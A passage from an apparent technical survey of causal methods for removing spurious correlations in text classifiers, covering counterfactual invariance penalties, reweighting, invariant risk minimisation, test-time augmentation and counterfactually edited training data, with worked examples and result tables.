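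To learn C, they train a mapping that gives similar outputs for R₀ and R₁, and add a term that stops it from giving every text the same output. To get Φ, they divide the text into ten segments, average the vectors from BERT's first layer within each, and pass the overall average through a small network. At prediction time, the method keeps the text's own C, pairs it with the Φ of other texts in the batch, and averages 20 such predictions, which approximates the inner sum of the front-door formula. The outer sum disappears because the text fully determines C.

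Both experiments add artificial markers to real Amazon and Yelp reviews. In the first, the marker is a suffix on "the" and "and" that agrees with the sentiment label 90% of the time in training. In the second, the marker is a string naming Amazon or Yelp, to imitate a source associated with one label. Yu and colleagues originally called this second experiment the real-world simulation. The tests reduce the agreement in steps to 10%. The table gives F1 for standard training, for the causal method, and for weight averaging, which averages the model's weights from several points in training and makes no causal assumptions.

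| Experiment | Agreement in test data | Standard training | Weight averaging | Causal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix, Amazon | 90% | 92.4 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| | 50% | 70.8 | 75.8 | 74.3 |
| | 10% | 49.3 | 59.8 | 56.4 |
| Suffix, Yelp | 90% | 92.9 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| | 50% | 71.2 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| | 10% | 49.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Source name | 90% | 91.4 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| | 50% | 64.8 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
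| | 10% | 37.8 | 47.4 | 49.2 |

Causal fine-tuning beat standard training by 7 to 11 points under the largest shift. Weight averaging did better than causal fine-tuning with the suffixes and slightly worse with the source names. With the source names, the difference at 50% agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.62). When Yu and colleagues made the suffix four times as strong, causal fine-tuning beat weight averaging by about 1 point at 10% agreement, and at eight times the strength the two performed equally well. In the suffix experiment, causal fine-tuning's advantage over standard training disappeared at about 7,000 training examples per label.

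A classifier that ignored the marker would score about the same in every test. The causal method lost 35 to 41 points, and in the source-name experiment it did no better than guessing between two equally common labels.

Other results in the paper suggest why. A simple classifier trained on the frozen vector R₀ scored 15.3 in the source-name test with 10% agreement, so it relied almost exclusively on the marker. The frozen BERT therefore represents the marker too, and a mapping that keeps what R₀ and R₁ share can keep the marker along with the sentiment. A version of the method that predicted from C alone fell from 91.1 to 42.3 as agreement dropped, so C was not stable. Comparing the two vectors still helped. When Yu and colleagues replaced R₀ with a second copy of R₁, the score at 10% agreement fell from 49.2 to 37.2, which is about what standard training scored.

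### The assumption each method needs

Texts and labels alone cannot identify a confounder. Suppose a classifier predicts whether people smoke from what they write, and people who use a certain word smoke more often. A robust classifier should use the word if it is "lighter", but not if it is "leggings" and the difference is due to gender. The counts of words and labels can be the same in both cases, so without a record of gender, any method needs an assumption to tell them apart.

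| Method | What it assumes in place of a record of Z | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation matching (Landeiro and Culotta) | The classifier for Z is wrong equally often for both labels, and as often as on its own data | It mistakes women for men more often in one city |
| Learned clusters (Zhu and colleagues) | The features that are easiest to learn reflect the author's background | An easy cue is real evidence of the trait |
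| Domain vectors (Wang and colleagues) | Features that work across the recorded domains will work in an unrecorded one | A familiar word has a new meaning there |
| Reasoning as mediator (*Causal Prompting*) | The written reasoning carries the prompt's whole effect on the answer, and the confounder doesn't affect it | The model answers from a cue that it never mentions |
| Frozen and fine-tuned vectors (Yu and colleagues) | Whatever the two vectors share is stable and carries the text's whole effect on the label | The pre-trained model already represents the spurious cue |

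Correlation matching is the easiest of these to check. An analyst who records Z for a few hundred training texts can compare the true correlation with the estimate and see whether the errors differ by label. The same sample would show whether learned clusters correspond to a known attribute such as age. For the two front-door methods, the sample can reveal a confounder that affects the mediator, but it can't rule out unrecorded ones.

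## Training penalties derived from the causal graph

When the training data record Z, a developer can add a penalty to the usual loss instead of averaging predictions. The penalty grows when the classifier's outputs depend on Z in a way that the causal graph rules out. It also affects what the encoder learns. The trained classifier does not need the value of Z for new texts.

Veitch and colleagues defined what it means for Z not to matter to a prediction, then derived the right penalty for each graph from that definition.

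### Counterfactual invariance

Write X(z) for the text that would have existed had Z been z, with everything else the same. If Z is a film's genre, X(comedy) and X(horror) are the reviews that one person with one opinion would write about a comedy and about a horror film. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

except in cases that have probability zero.

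Only one of these texts exists, so nobody can check the equation on collected data. An analyst can imitate the missing text by swapping an actor's name, but rewriting a whole document so that only its sentiment changes is much harder.

Veitch and colleagues prove that if Z takes discrete values, the part of the text that Z does not affect, X_Z^⊥, is well defined, and a classifier f is invariant to Z exactly when it depends only on that part. Any independence between X_Z^⊥ and Z that follows from the graph must therefore also hold between f(X) and Z, which can be tested because both are observed.

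### What each graph implies

Two variables in a graph can be associated if an open path connects them. Holding a variable fixed closes a path that runs through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path, in which case fixing it opens the path.

Take the anti-causal case first, with star ratings as the label and genre as Z. Two kinds of path lead from X_Z^⊥ to genre:

- X_Z^⊥ ← Y ↔ Z, where the double arrow stands for confounding or selection
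- X_Z^⊥ ← Y → X_Y∧Z ← Z, through the part of the text that both rating and genre affect

Holding the rating fixed closes both, so an invariant classifier satisfies

f(X) ⟂ Z | Y

Among reviews with the same rating, good or bad, the classifier's scores have the same distribution for comedies as for horror films. Its scores can still differ between genres overall. If 70% of comedy reviews and 30% of horror reviews have good ratings, a perfect classifier predicts good ratings at those two rates.

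For helpfulness votes, where the text causes the label, suppose that a confounder U such as product type links sentiment to votes. The paths are now X_Z^⊥ → Y ← X_Y∧Z ← Z and X_Z^⊥ → Y ← U → Z. The label is a collider on both, so they are closed as long as nobody conditions on the votes:

f(X) ⟂ Z

Comparing reviews with the same label would be a mistake here. Suppose there are two equally common products, and half the reviews of each contain sizing information. Buyers of the first write only positive reviews and click "helpful" on every review. Buyers of the second write only negative reviews and click "helpful" only on those with sizing information. A classifier that uses only sizing information is invariant to sentiment, but it fails the conditional test because all the helpful negative reviews contain sizing information and only half of the helpful positive ones do.

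If examples are selected into the dataset based on votes Y and sentiment Z, the path X_Z^⊥ → Y → included ← Z is open, because every example in the dataset was included. Holding the votes fixed closes this path but opens the two paths on which the votes are a collider. The condition f(X) ⟂ Z | Y therefore follows only if there is no confounder and the association is purely spurious, meaning that the rest of the text adds no information about the label once X_Z^⊥ and Z are known.

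| How the data arose | Condition on an invariant classifier | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | f(X) ⟂ Z given Y | None, and both confounding and selection may be present |
| Text causes label, confounding only | f(X) ⟂ Z | None |
| Text causes label, selection only | f(X) ⟂ Z given Y | The association is purely spurious |

The theorem gives no condition for data in which the text causes the label and both confounding and selection are present. A site that collects only popular reviews of books and clothes could easily produce such data.

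Fairness researchers call the unconditional version demographic parity and the version conditional on Y equalised odds. They often debate the choice between the two as an ethical question. Veitch and colleagues point out that counterfactual fairness, which is the same as counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute, implies one or the other depending on how the data arose.

### Turning the condition into a penalty

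To use a condition in training, the developer needs a number that is zero when two sets of outputs have the same distribution and larger the more they differ. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = max over ω in Ω of (average of ω under P − average of ω under Q)

Ω is a set of test functions. If the two distributions differ, some function in the set has different averages under them, and the MMD is the largest such difference. With a suitable set, nobody has to search through the functions, because a kernel k, a measure of how close two outputs are, gives the squared MMD directly:

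MMD² ≈ average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b)

where the a's are the outputs for texts with Z = 0 and the b's those for texts with Z = 1. A common kernel is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2γ²), with γ setting the distance at which outputs count as different. Suppose that γ is 1, that two texts with Z = 0 score −1 and 0, and that two with Z = 1 score 1 and 2. The squared MMD is 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.22 = 1.16. If the second pair also scored −1 and 0, it would be zero.

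The two penalties for a binary Z are

marginal penalty = MMD( P(f(X) | Z=0), P(f(X) | Z=1) )

conditional penalty = Σ_y MMD( P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=y), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=y) )

and training minimises the average loss plus λ times the penalty that matches the graph. For a Z with many values, the developer can sort it into bins and add up the MMD over all pairs of bins, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) does with the length of a response.

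One training step for BERT, with the settings in Veitch and colleagues' experiments, goes as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 texts with their labels and recorded values of Z.
2. Run them through the model, which gives the log-probability of each label for each text, and compute the usual loss.
3. Sort the outputs by Z for the marginal penalty, or by both Y and Z for the conditional one.
4. Compute the MMD between the outputs for Z = 0 and those for Z = 1. For the conditional penalty, do this separately for each label and add the results.
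5. Multiply by λ, add the loss, and adjust all the model's weights to reduce the total.

The batch is much larger than the batches of a few dozen texts that developers often use to fine-tune BERT. The conditional penalty needs a large batch because it compares groups that may be rare. In the MultiNLI training set, entailed sentences with a negation word make up 0.7% of the data. A batch of 1,024 contains about eight of them, and a batch of 32 usually contains none.

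### The guarantee under shift and its price

Veitch and colleagues also prove a result about new data. It covers datasets that have the same causal graph and the same overall label frequencies as the training data, and differ only in how common the confounder's values are or in the rule for inclusion. Among invariant classifiers, the one with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution then also has the lowest expected loss on the new one. A developer can therefore choose the best invariant classifier without seeing any new data, provided that one of these holds:

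- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, there is selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The text causes the label, there is confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the text and the confounder contribute to the label separately: Y = g(X_Z^⊥) + h(U) + noise.

The anti-causal proof takes one line. The best prediction from X_Z^⊥ is

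P(Y | X_Z^⊥) ∝ P(X_Z^⊥ | Y) · P(Y)

and neither factor on the right changes. The requirement that P(Y) stays the same excludes the smoking example, in which the overall rate fell.

The third case needs its extra assumption because a confounder can change how well the text predicts the label. If sizing information makes clothes reviews helpful but not book reviews, how well it predicts helpfulness depends on the proportion of reviews that are about clothes. A classifier trained mostly on book reviews would give sizing information too little weight when used on a clothes site.

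Even where the guarantee holds, the best invariant classifier may not perform best in the worst case. Suppose people write "scared me to death" whenever they like a horror film, and never otherwise. Then in every dataset the theorem covers, every review containing the phrase has a good rating. An invariant classifier has to ignore the phrase, since the same person would not have written it about a comedy. If the texts contain no other information, it can only make the same guess for every text, and a classifier that uses the phrase does better in all of these datasets. Veitch and colleagues give this counterexample in the abstract form X = AND(Y, Z).

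The two classifiers are the same if the association is purely spurious and every value of Z occurs with more than one label. Under these conditions, any classifier that benefits from using Z does so on particular combinations of Z and Y, and using Z hurts its performance on a dataset where the opposite combinations are common.

### Experiments on reviews and sentence pairs

The most direct test used the altered Amazon reviews described earlier, because their counterfactual versions can be produced exactly. Z, which set the suffix on the altered words, matched the star label in only 30% of the 13,315 training reviews. Veitch and colleagues swapped the suffixes in test reviews and counted how often the predicted label flipped. The reviewer's rating causes the text, so the conditional penalty fits the graph. It reduced the flip rate to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the marginal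 penalty.

Strong marginal penalties also made the classifier much less accurate on data like the training data. The reviews were sampled so that 30% of one suffix group and 70% of the other were positive. An accurate classifier would therefore predict positive more often in the second group, but the marginal penalty pushes the classifier to treat the two groups alike.

A second set of experiments used a more complex attribute than suffixes. Z was whether the review had a low or high star rating, as a stand-in for sentiment. The classifier predicted helpfulness votes in the causal task and whether the product had the category tag "Clothing" in the anti-causal one. To test sensitivity, Veitch and colleagues replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa, which changes only some of a review's sentiment. On both tasks, the penalty that matched the graph made predictions less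 sensitive to the swaps.

On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to sentiment than it was with no penalty. This is probably because 70% of the negative reviews in the training data had the tag, compared with 30% of the positive ones. A classifier that used only information about the product would therefore assign the tag more often to negative reviews. To even out its scores between the two groups, it has to raise the score when it detects positive sentiment, which is the dependence the developer wanted to remove.

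They then varied the association between Z and the label in the test data, keeping the training data at 0.3. At 0.5 there is no association, and above that it is reversed. Accuracy under standard training fell steeply as the association reversed, and at 0.8 the helpfulness classifier did worse than chance. The matching penalty gave the best accuracy under shift on each task, but somewhat lower accuracy than standard training at 0.3, where the spurious cue still works. The researchers created the shift on the helpfulness task by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful, so it is cleaner than a shift caused by changes in a site's products and readers would be.

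On MultiNLI, where Z indicates whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, the conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy substantially and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did not improve on standard training. When λ was too large, the model gave every pair the same label, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

A classifier that is invariant to negation in this sense can still read "The differential will not grow" correctly. The counterfactual text is the contradiction that the worker would have written without using a negation word, rather than the same sentence with "not" deleted, so its label is still "contradiction".

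### Independence without invariance

The conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, because they concern distributions of outputs over many texts. For example, a classifier that labels half the texts positive for each value of Z can meet the conditions even if changing Z would flip every prediction, because equal numbers would flip in each direction.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* calculates the size of this gap when Z and the output are both binary and there are no other variables. If a share p of the outputs is negative for each value of Z, the share of cases whose output would stay the same if Z changed can be anything from |1 − 2p| to 1. That range is 0 to 1 for p = 0.5 and 0.8 to 1 for p = 0.9. Infinitely many causal models fit the same data, and only one of them is invariant. More generally, no set of independences bounds how often the output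 would stay the same.

The paper's other main result is that, in almost all models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that use nothing Z affects. If Z affects every variable, only a constant is invariant. A reviewer's mood or an author's gender plausibly influences every sentence they write, which would leave X_Z^⊥ empty. The suffix experiment avoids this problem because removing the suffixes recovers text that Z did not affect. For sentiment or gender, the realistic aim is to reduce dependence on Z, and a low penalty cannot confirm that this has happened for individual texts. Tests on edited texts, such as those with swapped adjectives, provide separate evidence.

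A classifier can also satisfy the independence while Z still influences it if some values of Z are absent from the training data, or if the graph omits a common cause of Z and the text.

### Weighting the data before applying the penalty

The conditional penalty splits each batch by label, which leaves few examples for each comparison. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, avoid this for anti-causal data. They first weight the examples so that Y and Z become unrelated:

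u(y, z) = P(y) · P(z) / P(y, z)

In the smoking example, non-smoking women get a weight of 3 and smoking women 0.78. Smoking men get 1.4 and non-smoking men 0.6. In the weighted data, 70% of both women and men smoke. The path from X_Z^⊥ through Y to Z is then closed without holding Y fixed, so the marginal condition is the right one. Training minimises

Σᵢ uᵢ · loss(xᵢ, yᵢ) + α · MMD²

with the weights inside the MMD too. The MMD compares the encoder's representations instead of the final outputs.

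With unlimited data, the weights alone would remove the shortcut. In a finite sample, a few heavily weighted examples dominate and make training erratic. The penalty steadies training by restricting the set of possible models. It also limits how much the loss can rise when the link between Y and Z changes. If the MMD in the weighted distribution is at most τ and the representation determines the label, the loss on any distribution with a different link is less than 2τ above the loss on the weighted distribution. Without the weights, the marginal penalty conflicts with accuracy, as it did in the suffix experiment.

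The experiments used images, so they are only indirect evidence for text. In one, a network was trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using data in which most of the women but few of the men had it. The measure is AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Training method | Same link as in training | No link between sex and pneumonia |
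|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The conditional penalty is consistent with the graph but did worse than the weighted marginal one. Makar and colleagues suspect that the small groups within each batch made it unstable. They also found that the penalty can overfit, so that outputs look independent of Z on the training data but not on new data. They therefore discard every candidate model whose MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, and choose the most accurate of the rest.

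Whether weighting helps depends on the causal graph, as does the choice of penalty. If the text causes the label Y and a confounder links Y to Z, weighting examples by Y and Z has the same effect as selecting them by Y and Z. Sizing information that was unrelated to sentiment in the original data becomes related to sentiment in the weighted data, and the marginal penalty then discourages a useful feature. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same general conclusion, that balancing often fails to remove the intended dependence and can interfere with regularisation.

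### Several environments instead of a recorded Z

All these penalties require someone to name and record Z. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) requires only that the training data come from several environments, such as hospitals, websites or years, and that the developer keep data from each environment separate. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the method with photographs of cows. If 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in another stand on green pasture, the link between grass and cows is strong but varies, which suggests that a classifier should not rely on it. In Eisenstein's toy language, "pizza" would show up as spurious in the same way if diners in two cities liked it to different degrees.

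A small regression shows the principle. A cause X₁ produces Y, which in turn produces X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Let σ² be 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing Y on X₁ and X₂ together gives them coefficients of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The regression on both variables predicts better in each environment, but its coefficients don't carry over, and it fails badly if someone intervenes on X₂. Pooling the data leads to heavy use of X₂. So does minimising the loss in the worst environment, because this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the losses, as Arjovsky and colleagues show.

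IRM therefore looks for a representation Φ on which one final classifier w is the best possible in every environment:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w
subject to: w minimises R_e(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all w̄, for every environment e

R_e is the expected loss in environment e. Checking the constraint would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself and replaces w with a fixed multiplier of 1:

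minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

The gradient in the penalty shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in a given environment. If it is zero in every environment, rescaling would not reduce the loss in any of them.

#### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which the label generates some features in the same way in every environment and d_e others in a way that varies between environments. If the observations are a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the best invariant classifier only when there are more than d_e environments, because each environment removes about one direction in which the solution could use the varying features. With d_e or fewer, the solution uses the varying features and has a lower training loss than the invariant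 classifier. The condition is hard to meet with text from different hospitals, whose writing styles differ in far more ways than a study has hospitals.

With non-linear functions, extra training environments help only if they come close to covering the range of possible environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that behaves like the invariant one near the training environments and like a classifier trained the standard way everywhere else. Its penalty is almost zero, and it differs from the invariant classifier on an exponentially small share of the training data. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it matches the standard classifier on nearly every example, and if the spurious correlations reverse there, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. They prove that such a classifier exists and scores well on the objective, but not that ordinary training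 would find it.

#### A penalty that accepts the wrong solution

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version, IRMv1, has a weakness of its own, using an example with two bits of input. X₁ matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. X₂ matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The table gives the expected squared loss with unlimited data and with IRMv1's penalty made a strict constraint.

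| Predictor | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM, which uses only X₁ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version relies on X₂ more than standard training does, and a larger λ makes this worse, because its penalty depends on only one number in each environment. When the two bits disagree and X₁ indicates the positive label, the right prediction is 0.38 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. The learned predictor gives 0.29 in both, but its errors on these inputs cancel against its errors on the others, so rescaling its predictions would not reduce the loss and the penalty is zero. Adding environments does not remove this solution. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), which treats loss and penalty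 as competing objectives, also attributes the failure to extra "invariant" predictors that the relaxed constraint allows.

All three trained predictors pick the same label for every input because X₁ is the stronger signal. They differ in confidence, so the example shows a difference in loss, not accuracy. In neural networks trained on coloured digits with the same structure, IRMv1 did about as well as standard training, although it had done clearly better on the original version of the problem. Sampling noise is another difficulty. When Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities in three environments by half a percentage point or less, as a finite sample might, the strict version of IRM could do no better than always predicting 0. Benchmark results for IRM on text are reported with those for robust training.

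### Invariance at prediction time and in open-ended answers

Recent work applies the anti-causal graph to large language models, which few users can retrain. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the trained classifier M as it is and edit its input. For each value z of a known shortcut, a second model rewrites the text x to have that value, and the method averages the predictions:

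f_w(x) = Σ_z w_z(x) · M(x edited to z)

The paper proves that the best invariant classifier has this form, with weights P(z | the label-relevant content of x) taken from the training distribution. Backdoor adjustment uses P(z) instead, which is slightly inaccurate in the anti-causal case. In the smoking example, backdoor adjustment gave 0.86 for people who mention a lighter and 0.58 for people who don't. The exact weights give 0.88 and 0.54, because people who mention lighters are more often smokers and therefore more often women.

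In this graph, the shortcut shifts the classifier's log-odds by the same amount for every text:

log-odds of M(x edited to z) = log-odds of the best invariant prediction + log [P(z | Y=1) / P(z | Y=0)]

Equal weights therefore rank texts in the same order as the exact weights, though the probabilities can be wrong. Since users rarely know the training distribution, Matton and colleagues estimate the exact weights from the probability the language model assigns to each edited text. They use equal weights instead when the estimates appear unreliable in checks on unlabelled data.

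Six models were fine-tuned on data in which a shortcut feature was present in 95% of one class and 5% of the other. The test data reversed this correlation. In one task, the model judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the other, the model used biographies to distinguish attorneys from paralegals, and the shortcut was gender. During fine-tuning, some models learned to predict the whole input and others only the label. The table gives average AUROC.

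| Task | What fine-tuning predicted | Unedited input | Edited and averaged | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whole input | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Label only | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Occupation | Whole input | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Occupation | Label only | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Averaging over edits performed almost as well as balanced training in three of the four settings, without labelled data or access to the model's weights. The theory assumes that an edit changes only the shortcut. A fixed rule can replace the opinion sentence, and a language model can usually change names and pronouns. Sentiment or writing style would be harder to edit without changing other parts of the text.

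A model that writes free text has no single output whose distribution a penalty could compare. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares scores from a reward model, which is a model trained to rate answers. It uses about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. Where that difference should not affect the answer, training narrows the gap between the average scores of the two sets of answers. Requiring the answers to match word for word would be too strict, because it would penalise a change of pronoun. But reward models can rate the same answer differently when the prompt names another group, so one version of the method rewrites the answers to refer to the same group and scores them all under the same prompt. Any remaining gap then reflects the answers themselves.

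## Word effects and counterfactually edited training texts

A developer can also change the training texts instead of the loss function. If most reviews containing the word "free" are negative, adding positive reviews that contain it weakens the correlation. The developer can create these by rewriting negative reviews, which requires knowing which words make them negative.

### A word as a treatment

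In a drug trial, the effect of the drug is the difference in outcome between patients who take it and similar patients who don't. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, apply this idea to words. The treatment is the presence of a word in a sentence, and the outcome is the sentence's label, 1 for positive and −1 for negative. Nobody assigns words to sentences at random, so they use matching. For each sentence s that contains the word w, they find the sentence s* without w whose context is most similar, and average the differences in label over the N sentences that contain w:

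τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

BERT turns the context, up to five words on either side of the word, into a vector. For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence. Its match has "rare" in place of "refreshing" and comes from a negative sentence, so the pair contributes 2 to the effect of "refreshing". A positive sentence about a film "under the direction of spielberg" matches another positive sentence about a director called Kevin, so that pair contributes 0 to the effect of "spielberg".

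The outcome here is the label a reader would give the sentence, not the star rating its author had already chosen.

A small dataset rarely contains two sentences that differ in only one word. If the match is poor, the labels may differ because of the other words. Wang and Culotta therefore use the effect as one of several inputs to a second classifier, which sorts words into spurious and genuine. The other inputs include the average similarity of the matches and the effect in the five closest ones. They trained this classifier on 113 to 264 hand-labelled words per dataset, and its AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.82. All these words were strongly correlated with the label, so the strength of the correlation was little help in telling them apart.

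They then removed the words most likely to be spurious from a sentiment classifier. On sentences where these words mislead the classifier, such as a negative sentence that mentions Spielberg, AUROC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle book reviews. It fell by about 20 points on sentences where the same words help. Those sentences were more common, so overall performance declined.

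### Generated counterfactual reviews

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, keep the spurious words and add new reviews instead:

1. Train a logistic regression classifier and list the words with large coefficients.
2. For each listed word, find the most similar context that has a different listed word in it and the opposite label.
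3. Treat the word as causal if the similarity of the two contexts is above 0.95.
4. In each training review, replace the causal words with antonyms and reverse the label.
5. Train a new classifier on the original and rewritten reviews together.

In the Kindle data, "free" is common in negative reviews, such as "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". The method replaces "boring" with "interesting" and labels the new sentence positive. "Free" then appears with both labels, and its coefficient shrinks from −1.41 to −0.92.

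The method rewrites only reviews that contain a word it recognises as causal, so the coefficient doesn't reach zero. Suppose "free" appears in 80 negative and 20 positive reviews. Rewriting all of them would give 100 of each, but rewriting half would give 90 negative and 60 positive.

The automatic search was precise but found few words. It picked 23 words for the Kindle data. Human annotators agreed with 19 of them, but their own list had 264. The table shows accuracy on original reviews and on reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment.

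| Words replaced in the added reviews | Films, original | Films, edited | Kindle, original | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added reviews | 81.6% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Found automatically | 74.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Chosen by people from the whole vocabulary | 77.3% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% |

The gains on edited reviews are large, but testing on them favours the method because they differ from the originals in the same way as the added training reviews do. The gains don't show how well the classifier would handle ordinary reviews from another source.

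### Necessary and sufficient words

A word's measured effect also depends on its neighbours. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", removing "excellent" leaves a positive sentence, so matching finds almost no effect. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this on Kindle reviews. The average effect of a positive word was 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words, and 0.239 when it had three more positive than negative words. A method that keeps only words with large effects could therefore discard "excellent" as spurious.

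They turn to the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, which Joshi and colleagues used to classify spurious features. Let T be 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and let X be the rest of the sentence. Y(1) is the label the sentence would have with the word and Y(0) the label without it, where 1 now means positive and 0 negative. For a positive word:

- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | T = 1, Y = 1, X). The sentence has the word and is positive, but would be negative without it.
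- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | T = 0, Y = 0, X). The sentence lacks the word and is negative, but would be positive with it.
- Probability of both: PNS = P(Y(0) = 0, Y(1) = 1 | X). The sentence is positive with the word and negative without it.

Each sentence either has the word or lacks it, so nobody observes both Y(1) and Y(0). The data give only the share of positive labels among sentences with the word, p₁, and among those without it, p₀. Suppose these are 70% and 50%. The word could produce this difference by turning 20% of the sentences positive and none negative, or by turning 50% positive and 30% negative. PN is 0.29 in the first case and 0.71 in the second.

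To decide between such cases, Cheng and colleagues assume monotonicity: a word may push sentences towards positive or towards negative, but never some one way and some the other. They also assume that, given the rest of the sentence, the presence of the word is unrelated to Y(0) and Y(1), and that the word could be either present or absent. For a positive word, the probabilities are then

PNS = p₁ − p₀
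PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁
PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

PNS is the ordinary treatment effect, and the other two are that effect rescaled. Some made-up numbers show what the rescaling does.

| Word and context | p₀ | p₁ | Effect (PNS) | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent", no other sentiment word | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| "excellent", next to "marvelous" | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
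| "and", no sentiment word | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Sufficiency (PS) stays high when another positive word is present, because it is measured only on sentences that would be negative without the word in question. Necessity falls as much as the effect does, since a sentence with two positive words would stay positive if either were removed. The rescaling therefore corrects for neighbouring words only in PS.

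Negation violates monotonicity because "excellent" makes most sentences more positive but makes "The film was not ___" more negative. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that without monotonicity, the data give only a range for PN and PS. Their method assigns each word one direction based on its average effect, so in a negated sentence the formula can return a negative number, which cannot be a probability.

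The method ranks candidate words by a weighted sum of PN and PS and treats the top share as causal, with 20% working best. During training, it aims to keep a sentence's vector similar when spurious words are removed and to change it when causal words are removed. (The published formula for this part of the loss has the opposite sign.)

Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on one of three review datasets and tested them on another. Averaged over the six combinations, their method reached 83.1% accuracy with BERT, compared with 80.7% for standard training and 82.2% for the best method based on ordinary treatment effects. With RoBERTa, the figures were 86.9%, 85.1% and 86.1%. Accuracy also rose when training and test data came from the same dataset, by 3.1 points in one case with BERT. As with the clustering method of Zhu and colleagues, a gain without a shift between datasets suggests that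 part of the improvement comes from something other than removing spurious correlations.

Other methods apply the same probabilities to the coordinates of a text's vector instead of its words.

### Texts edited by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to edit whole texts, which avoided the search for causal words. Crowd workers rewrote film reviews to reverse the sentiment while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. For example, some put "realistic" in sarcastic quotation marks, some added "supposed to be" before "fantastic", and some changed a rating of 3 stars to 8.

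The reasoning is that a worker who reverses the sentiment of a horror film review has no reason to change the word "horror", so the word appears once with each label and no longer predicts sentiment. The researchers don't have to list the spurious features in advance.

For natural language inference, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. The whole project cost $10,778, and editing a review took about five minutes. The table shows accuracy for a simple linear classifier and for BERT.

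| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of them edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

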